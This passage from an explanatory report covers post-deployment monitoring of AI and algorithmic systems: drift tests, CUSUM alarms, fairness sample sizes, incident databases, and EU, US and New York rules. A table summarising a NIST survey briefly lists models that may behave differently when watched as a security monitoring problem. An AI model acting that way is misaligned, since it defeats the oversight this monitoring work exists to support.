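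The supplier has since announced that the cameras scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert. At the rate measured in the laboratory, there would have been about 62. A shorter watchlist or the updated software could explain the difference. If officers recorded every false alert, the real rate is probably below one in 100,000. The force would need to put recruits in the crowd again to find out how many wanted people the cameras still miss.

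## Monitoring of systems in use

The live pilot in Amsterdam measured a system for three months. Monitoring repeats such measurements for as long as a system runs, so it can catch later changes, such as a retrained model or caseworkers who have come to trust a tool too much. Many deployers do little monitoring. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift, a change in the data or in performance over time.

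### From log to investigation

A deployer who monitors a benefit fraud tool would go through six steps:

1. Log each request, including its inputs, the score, the version of the model, the caseworker's decision and the date. Without the version, nobody can tell later whether a retrained model or a new mix of claimants caused a change.
2. Compare recent inputs with those from a reference period, such as the first months after launch.
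3. Find out the correct answer for a random sample of requests, including some that the tool did not flag.
4. Calculate the error rates for each group, with margins of error.
5. Raise an alarm if an error rate, or a gap between groups, passes a level chosen in advance.
6. Investigate, then repair the tool, change the procedure around it or record why neither is necessary.

Logging requests and comparing inputs take little work once the software exists, but finding the correct answers takes much more because a person has to investigate each case.

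The alarm also needs a standard to compare the system's performance against. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes two, the system's performance before launch and a required minimum. A fairness monitor needs the required minimum as well, because a tool that has always been unfair would pass a comparison with its own past performance.

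The deployer must also choose a measure of fairness, as Amsterdam did. COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, became famous for a dispute over this choice. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that two audits can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data.

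An alarm does not show what caused the change. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an automatic method for diagnosing gaps, using artificial patient records for which they knew each gap's cause. The method checks whether a gap comes from inputs that act as proxies for a patient's group. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when the researchers gave it the wrong list of possible proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and gave no sign that it had failed. An investigator should therefore also read individual cases and check whether a data feed broke or a rule changed.

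Correcting a model that monitoring has wrongly flagged as unfair can make it less fair. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard correction, which gives each group its own threshold, to models for lending, criminal justice and other fields. The correction narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where it had been large, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the model had been nearly fair.

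### Comparing inputs with a reference period

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether a numerical input has drifted. Suppose the input is a claimant's savings. For every possible amount, the tester calculates the share of claimants with that much or less, first in the reference period and then in the recent one. The largest difference between the two shares is *D*. With *n* claimants in one period and *m* in the other, the difference is significant at the 5% level if

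*D* > 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*n* × *m*))

Suppose each period has 1,000 claimants and the largest difference occurs at £500. In the reference period, 62% of claimants had savings of £500 or less, and now 70% do. The difference, *D*, is 0.08, which is above the limit of 0.061, so claimants' savings have probably changed.

With 100,000 claimants in each period, the limit would be only 0.006, and the test would detect shifts too small to matter. A deployer should therefore also set a minimum shift size. DWP does this in its fairness figures, where it calls a ratio between groups "notable" only if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

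Drift can be large enough to notice without a test. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, describe a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. Staff then temporarily turned it off. But a model can also lose accuracy while its inputs stay steady, if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

### Repeated tests and the cumulative sum

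An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. A deployer who tests each week's new data for a year has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm, even if nothing changes, and should expect two or three. Monitoring ten separate gaps would produce about 26 false alarms a year. Testing all the data collected so far each week, instead of only the new data, reduces the chance of at least one false alarm in the year to about one in three.

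The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses, so it can detect a small gap that persists for months. The deployer would miss such a gap by simply demanding stronger evidence each week. Factories have long used CUSUM to detect when a machine slips out of adjustment. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* recommends it for subtle, gradual changes.

Let *x* be this week's measurement, such as the gap between two groups in the share flagged. The deployer chooses an acceptable value, a small slack that allows for noise, and an alarm level *h*. The running total *S* starts at zero and changes each week by this rule:

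new *S* = max(0, old *S* + *x* − acceptable value − slack)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds *h*. Narla used an acceptable gap of 0.1, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.1. Here is an invented run with those settings:

| Week | Gap in share flagged | Gap − 0.11 | Running total *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | +0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
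| 5 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.15 | +0.04 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.12 (alarm) |

No single week looks alarming, but the excesses add up. Because *S* cannot fall below zero, good results in the first year do not mask bad results in the second. Narla contrasts this with Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, a commercial monitor that evaluates each period separately.

A CUSUM also raises false alarms, and engineers describe how often by the average run length, the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. In the textbook case, the weekly measurement varies around its acceptable value with normally distributed noise, and the slack is half a standard deviation:

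| Method | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test each week at the 5% level | 20 weeks | 6 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm level of 4 standard deviations | 336 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM, alarm level of 5 standard deviations | 930 weeks | 10 weeks |

At a detection delay of about two weeks, the CUSUM with the lower alarm level raises one false alarm for about every 17 that weekly tests raise.

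Those figures assume that the deployer knows how noisy the measurement is. Narla's fixed settings would suit only large groups. If a tool flags 30% of both groups and each has 25 people a week, chance alone produces an average weekly gap in flag rates of about 0.10, and the monitor would usually raise a false alarm within two months.

Roy and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran a CUSUM on artificial patients with 16 diseases. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on the generated set of patients than on the disease. All 27 false alarms came from some sets, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from others. A hospital that copies another hospital's alarm level could therefore get constant false alarms or miss every real shift. Roy and colleagues, like Narla, tested their monitor only on simulated changes, so neither study shows how well a CUSUM detects unfairness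 in a live system.

### Why fairness alarms are slow

Suppose a tool's false positive rate is 10% in one group and 12.2% in another. The second rate is 22% higher, the same relative difference that Amsterdam found between women and men. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a single test at the 5% level, the deployer needs *n* people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

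Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The result is

*n* = 7.85 × (0.090 + 0.107) / 0.000484 ≈ 3,200

The comparison can include only people whom the tool should not have flagged, so the deployer must know the ground truth for each person. If the deployer checks 100 such people per group each week, the comparison takes 32 weeks. By then, the tool will have wrongly flagged about 70 more of the checked people in the second group than in the first.

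Large gaps show up much sooner:

| False positive rates | People needed in each group | Weeks at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 2 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 | 7 |
| 10% and 12.2% | about 3,200 | 32 |
| 10% and 11.1% | about 12,200 | 122 |

A CUSUM can still take months to detect a small gap between groups. With 100 people per group each week, the measured weekly gap has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so a true gap of 2.2 points is half a standard error. With an alarm level of 4, the CUSUM would take about 27 weeks on average to detect it.

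Differences between groups in the rate of missed cases usually take longer to detect, because the condition is rare. To tell a true positive rate of 80% from one of 75%, the deployer needs about 1,100 fraudulent requests in each group. If one request in 20 is fraudulent, the deployer has to check about 22,000 requests per group.

Small samples can also make an unfair system look fair. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The model caught 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients, but the paper concludes that it was fair across groups because the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The margins of error suggest that there were only about 15 events among Black patients. The unit would have needed about 45 events in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The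 result is therefore only weak evidence that the model is fair, and a good reason to collect more data.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes that auditors calculate the smallest gap they could detect in a group of a given size. Groups too small to reveal a gap fall into what Ferrara calls a "no-power zone". Publishing the smallest detectable gap next to each result would let readers tell whether a test found no gap because the system is fair or because the group was too small. Roy and colleagues confirmed that this figure matters by comparing 15 ways of dividing patients into groups and counting how many diseases showed a significant gap. The count correlated more strongly with the size of the gap relative to the smallest detectable one (0.78) than with the size of the gap alone (0.56).

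### When the deployer checks only flagged cases

Caseworkers usually investigate only the requests that a tool flags. Their findings give the tool's precision, but not its true positive rate or false positive rate, because those also depend on the requests it didn't flag.

DWP partly solves this with the unflagged requests it mixes in, which are a random sample of those the model rated low risk. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests, and finds that requests the model flags are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in the combined sample. The ratio could not exceed 2 if half the sample were high risk, so the department must have sampled or weighted the two kinds according to how common they are. In that case, multiplying the ratio by the share of requests flagged gives the true positive rate. For example, if the model flagged 5% of requests,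 it would catch about 15% of the fraud that caseworkers can recognise.

An invented example shows how a deployer can estimate both error rates from such a sample. A tool flags 500 of 10,000 requests. Caseworkers check all 500 and find that 300 are fraudulent. They also check a random 190 of the 9,500 unflagged requests, or one in 50, and find four that are fraudulent. Each of these four stands for 50 requests, so the tool missed about 200 frauds:

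true positive rate = 300 / (300 + 200) = 60%

false positive rate = 200 / (200 + 9,300) = 2.1%

With only four cases, the number of missed frauds could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 510, so the true positive rate could be anywhere from 37% to 85%. The false positive rate stays between 2.1% and 2.2%.

A deployer who checks every flag can therefore monitor false positive rates faster than the 32-week example suggests. If fraud is rare, nearly everyone the tool did not flag is honest, so the deployer can count them as honest without checking each one. There is no similar shortcut for measuring missed fraud.

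Confirmed fraud is scarce even in a large system. DWP has told MPs that caseworkers rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests in three years. That is about 45 a week across all groups of claimants.

### Unrecorded groups and private data

To compare error rates between groups, a deployer needs to know who belongs to each group. DWP's assessment lacks figures for race, sex and disability because the department analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered a question about it. People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. The department also found no direct proxies for any missing characteristic.

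A deployer in this position could ask a random sample of people directly, explain the purpose and keep the answers away from caseworkers. This costs money, and some people will still refuse. A cheaper method is to guess each person's group, for example from their name, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 10% and 20%, and the guesses are right for 80% of people in each group:

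people guessed to be in the first group: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

people guessed to be in the second group: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 6, so the deployer would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. If the guesses are wrong more often for people the tool wrongly flags, the error could be larger and harder to correct.

Privacy limits how much the deployer can log and share, since logs of requests contain personal data. The deployer can delete details that the monitor does not need, publish only totals, or let an outside auditor send code to run on the data, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. But the less detail the deployer keeps or shares, the harder it is to find unfairness towards small groups.

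### When decisions alter the records

A correct warning can be recorded as a false alarm when staff act on it and prevent the predicted harm. Suppose a hospital model raises 100 alerts, and 40 of those patients would deteriorate without help. If nurses prevent half of the 40 cases, only 20 alerts will look correct, and the model's precision will appear to be 20% instead of 40%. If nurses respond faster to one group of patients, the model will seem less precise for that group even if it predicts equally well for everyone.

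Staff can also alter the model's inputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives the example of a model that uses the timing of vital-sign checks. A high score may prompt a nurse to check the patient more often, and the extra checks then feed into the next score. Comparing patients before and after launch does not solve the problem, because other things change at the same time.

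One remedy is to run the model for a while and record its scores without showing them to anyone. Another is to introduce the system only in some places, chosen at random. A trial of this kind tested CONCERN, an early warning system that uses nurses' records, and preliminary results suggest that it reduced deaths by 35.6%. The trial measured the benefit to patients, which error rates can't measure. But hospitals can't withhold a system forever once they know it helps, so this comparison usually has to end early in the system's life.

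### Fairness over ten years of surgery

Davis and colleagues showed how fairness can change over a long period, using records of 1.7 million operations at hospitals for American military veterans. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or get pneumonia within 30 days. They then measured the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They made these predictions afterwards from old records, so staff never saw them. The study therefore does not describe a live tool, but its data were also not altered by staff acting on the predictions.

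The three models drifted in different ways. The readmission model got worse for Black and white patients alike, so the gap between them stayed about the same. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both races, but faster for Black patients. The accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three models.

Davis and colleagues also ran versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever predictions drifted too far from actual outcomes for patients overall. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration returned the accuracy gap between the sexes nearly to its original size for readmission, helped somewhat for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia. It improved the pneumonia model for both races but did not close the new gap between them.

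The pneumonia model's predicted probabilities had become less reliable for men, which narrowed the gap between men and women. Recalibrating the model helped men more, probably because they were 91% of the patients, and the gap returned. A monitor that tracked only the gap would have recorded the men's worsening predictions as an improvement in fairness, so monitors should report each group's own rate as well as the difference.

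From the first test, whether the models did better for women or for men depended on the measure. Their accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher for women, but the share of readmissions they caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonias was 18 points lower. The pneumonia gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 points, because only about 2,600 of the operations in that test were on women.

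### Repeated checks on live systems

DWP's advances model is a live system with more than one published fairness assessment. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports on an earlier one, which found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The later assessment, for 2024–25, again found disparities by age and nationality. The two do not form a clear trend, because the later one covers reported illness and joint claims by couples, and warns that neither is a substitute for disability or marital status.

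The later assessment also shows why the department shouldn't rely on a single ratio. The model was 49 times as likely to flag requests from claimants aged 66 and over as requests from those aged 35 to 44. This ratio alone could overstate how serious the disparity is, because the older claimants account for only 0.1% of the data. They qualify only through a younger partner or a transfer from an older benefit, so their requests may be unusual. The caseworkers' decisions suggest that the model does perform badly on these requests, because its flags on them were only 0.23 times as likely to be right as those on the 35-to-44 group.

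DWP has promised to repeat the analysis after retraining the model to see whether the disparities shrink. For the comparison to be useful, the department would need to keep the same groups and measures and publish the number of people in each group. It could also run the old and new models on the same requests for a few weeks, so that a change in who applies is not mistaken for an effect of retraining.

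Hospitals can also check fairness on incoming patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity at several hospitals. The model's performance in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and the study found no other major differences. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because precision is lower where sepsis is rarer, even if the error rates are equal. An alert for low precision would therefore flag groups with little sepsis, and the hospital would need to check the error rates before concluding that the model was at fault.

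### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026 NIST published AI 800-4, a survey of the obstacles to monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 papers. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part in the workshops. The survey pays particular attention to generative AI and divides monitoring into six categories:

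| Category | What the deployer watches | One of the reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too little reliable ground truth |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want |
| Security | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Models that may behave differently when watched |
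| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Few checks for breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Some gaps affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring and often do not know what to measure. Providers may not know how customers use their models, while deployers struggle to keep up with suppliers' frequent changes. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and competition encourages companies to release products quickly. One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", so problems may go unaddressed even when monitoring detects them.

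Human factors made up a larger share of the comments at the workshops than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected them. The survey shows what concerned the participants, but not how common each problem is or how much harm it causes.

This scheme has no separate category for fairness. A deployer could look for unequal error rates under functionality, compliance or large-scale impacts, or under none of the three. The human-factors gaps are mostly about active users, whom the deployer can ask for feedback more easily than passive users.

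### What incident databases add

Incident databases collect reports of harm from many systems. Rao and colleagues list the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. These databases can reveal kinds of failure that no tester thought of. If several hospitals report the same fault, a provider can look for a common cause that no single hospital would have noticed. Even one well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, and testers can turn it into a new bench test.

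Reports alone can't show how often a system fails, because their number depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × rate of harm per use × chance that someone reports a harm

Suppose a database has 12 reports about a face-matching product that police used for 10 million searches, and four about another that they used for 200,000. The first product has more reports but a lower rate, at 1.2 per million searches compared with 20 per million for the second. Using these rates to compare harm assumes that people report the same share of harms for both products. If the first product's harms were 20 times less likely to reach the database, it would be the more harmful product per search.

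The chance that an incident is reported varies widely. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and organisations have little incentive to report their own failures. A rise in reports may therefore come from more harm, more use or more attention from journalists. Each database also has its own inclusion criteria, so adding their totals could count some incidents twice and leave out others.

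Reports of harm are a poor basis for comparing groups, because a group that is less likely to learn of errors or complain about them will seem to suffer less harm. Some harms also produce no individual case that anyone could report. An employer's screening tool that slightly lowers the chances of thousands of older applicants could do more damage than one spectacular error, but no applicant could tell that the tool was why they weren't hired.

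A legal duty to report serious incidents would make incident counts more complete, but it would not provide the number of uses. Deployers could publish that number, broken down by group where known. Essex Police's supplier gave a count of faces scanned, which made it possible to estimate an upper limit on the rate of false alerts. Estimating a rate of harm also requires checking a random sample of unreported cases.

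## What laws and regulators require before and after release

A legal duty can make a provider or deployer collect evidence that it would prefer not to pay for or publish. The European Union's AI Act, the US rules for medical devices, New York City's law on hiring tools and Colorado's law on AI in important decisions all do this, but they require different evidence from different parties. Under most of them, a passive user can see very little of that evidence.

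### The AI Act before release

The AI Act's main testing and monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two kinds. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component of products under those laws also counts as high-risk. A tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The Act does not apply to DWP's advances model, since Britain is outside the EU.

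*Article 10* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and must take account of where and in what setting it will be used. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. A provider whose training data differed from ordinary applications as much as Amsterdam's did would probably have to justify using them under Article 10.

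According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, the finished system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider may choose the accuracy metrics but must state them and the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider could truthfully declare a fraud tool's precision on a test set that was half fraud, even if its precision would be far lower among real applicants. Under Article 13, the provider must report performance on specific groups only "when appropriate".

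The article also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. Read literally, it excludes a fixed model whose decisions shape the records on which the provider trains its successor, although the harm could be the same.

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider can run these tests in a lab. Article 60 also allows, but doesn't require, a trial in real conditions, usually with the participants' consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to extend this option to more kinds of product.

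For most Annex III uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance. Only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body.

### The AI Act after release

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to have a monitoring system that "actively and systematically" gathers and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses this data to check that the AI system still meets the requirements it had to meet before release. Much of the data has to come from deployers, but the article's wording is only that they "may" provide it. The article does not specify a measure of fairness, a sample size or how often to check.

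According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, make sure that any input data they control are representative, and monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. The quality of this monitoring therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If a provider tells a welfare office to watch for crashes and unusual scores, the office could follow the instructions faithfully and never compare error rates between groups.

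Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That can be too short to detect a small gap in error rates between groups. The Act requires a period suited to the system's purpose, so a deployer could reasonably keep the logs longer, subject to data protection law.

Police forces are partly exempt. The provider's monitoring does not cover their "sensitive operational data", and police deployers do not have to pass it on, so a provider of face-search software might never learn which matches were false. But police who search for a face in recorded images must document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. British inspectors found searches that nobody had logged, which would breach the EU rule.

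Before first using a system, some deployers must also assess its effect on people's rights. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool is exempt. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will oversee the system, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must send the result to the national authority and update it when circumstances change.

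This assessment focuses on passive users, but it is a forecast, so a city could complete it without counting any wrong flags. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so member states may demand more of public bodies. They have less freedom to change providers' duties, which the Act fully harmonises so that products can move between countries.

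Finally, Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. As Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains, these include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but only two days for some incidents, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). The authority must then act within seven days of receiving the report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting requirement is meant to provide early warning and make providers accountable.

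Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count as a serious incident, but rejected applicants can seldom detect it. Reports of such discrimination will therefore depend on how well the provider and deployer monitor the system.

### What applies in December 2026

The amendment of July 2026 left the Act's general start date at 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, but postponed most duties for high-risk systems:

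| Duty or permission | Who it concerns | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Using sensitive personal data to look for bias (Article 4a) | Providers and deployers | In force |
| Data quality, accuracy and robustness (Articles 10 and 15) | Providers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Monitoring, oversight and logs (Article 26) | Deployers | The same two dates |
| Assessment of effects on rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | 2 December 2027 |
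| Lifetime monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Providers | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without practical effect yet |

The last row needs explaining. The amendment did not postpone the chapter on monitoring and incidents, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. But neither the rules that define a high-risk system nor the requirements a provider would monitor against apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A provider therefore probably has no enforceable duty to monitor or report today, though this is not explicit in the amendment.

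Under that exemption, a company that sells one unit of a hiring tool before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A design change is a poor trigger for the requirements, because input shift can make a system inaccurate or unfair without one.

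Article 4a removes one obstacle to fairness checks. Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including race, health and religion. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the amendment extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The article does not require them to use the data, so a deployer that would rather not learn of bias can choose not to.

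An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Nobody outside the organisation may receive or access the sensitive data, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor would therefore find it easier to send code to the organisation and receive totals back, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam. Deletion will also make long-term monitoring awkward, because a deployer may have to ask people about their race or health again to find out whether the correction lasted.

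### The complaint about cost and vagueness

Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the duties for high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. In the amendment's preamble, EU legislators agree that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, but they attribute this more to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities than to the duties themselves.

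A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as an "appropriate" level of robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also found legal shortcomings in Article 15 and noted that scholars had paid the subject little attention.

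Legislators responded by allowing more time, simplifying paperwork for smaller companies and promising guidance. They also dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template so that each provider could fit its monitoring system to its own organisation. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first monitoring duties take practical effect.

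This lowers costs but makes the requirements vaguer. A binding template would have told providers what to measure and let authorities compare products. Useful evidence doesn't have to be expensive. For example, checking a few hundred randomly chosen flags is enough to estimate a fraud tool's precision. Separate figures for small groups cost far more, so a reasonable rule could require them only from large deployers.

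Articles 10, 15, 26 and 27 do not yet apply, so no authority can have punished anyone for breaching them. Once they do, most breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products before hospitals can buy them. The maker of a tool that reads chest X-rays, for example, usually has to show that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. To do this, the maker typically tests the finished software on stored images with known diagnoses, and sometimes also studies how well doctors read the images with and without it.

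A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this review, and Epic sold its original sepsis model without FDA authorisation.

An AI tool poses a problem for a regulator that approves a fixed product, because its maker will want to retrain it. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve future changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The agency's guidance of December 2024 describes three parts:

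1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining the X-ray tool on images from a new type of scanner.
2. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also sets the performance that the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker does not need a new application to release an update that follows it. If the retrained model misses its target, the maker should not release it. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

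This gives makers a reason to decide on their tests before they see the results. But the plan governs changes to the model. If a hospital buys another scanner or starts to treat older patients, the model's inputs change but the model does not, so the plan doesn't necessarily trigger a new test at that hospital.

The FDA relies largely on reports of harm to monitor how devices perform in use. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. The agency can also order a manufacturer to study certain higher-risk devices after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new duty.

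Reports of harm are better at revealing obvious device failures, such as a pump stopping, than tumours missed by a model. When an X-ray tool misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and the delay looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Patients can read the FDA's summaries of its decisions, search its public database of reports, and file reports themselves, but they have no general right to learn how accurate the tool is at their hospital or for people like them.

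### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring the results of a fairness test to be public. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

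The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In this invented example, an employer's tool screened 900 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 125 | 25.0% | 1.00 |
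| Women | 400 | 80 | 20.0% | 0.80 |
| White men | 400 | 102 | 25.5% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 23 | 23.0% | 0.90 |
| White women | 300 | 68 | 22.7% | 0.89 |
| Black women | 100 | 12 | 12.0% | 0.47 |

The ratio for women as a whole is 0.80, which just meets the rule of thumb many employers use. But the tool selects Black women less than half as often as white men.

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap when an employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups may be equally likely to score above the median while one is much less likely to reach that cutoff.

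The audit normally uses historical data, collected when the tool was used on real applicants. An employer can rely on data pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but good results at most employers can hide bad results at one. The auditor may use test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and the summary must explain why test data was used.

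Even a perfect audit of this kind can't show whether the tool rejected qualified people, because it compares selection rates without ground truth about who was qualified. It also leaves out age and disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.47 ratio and keep using the tool, though it might then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so the other employers were not necessarily breaking it. An outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law. Employers with poor results also have the most reason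 to decide that they are exempt, so the published audits may show better results than audits of all employers' tools would.

Official checks were weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025) found that the department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

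The low number of complaints is unsurprising if most applicants never received a notice. The penalties are also small: up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Colorado's postponed law

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broader law covering AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care, education and similar matters. Providers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess a system's effects every year and after major changes, and review each year whether it was causing discrimination. The assessment had to list the metrics used to judge performance and describe monitoring after release, but the law did not prescribe a calculation like New York's.

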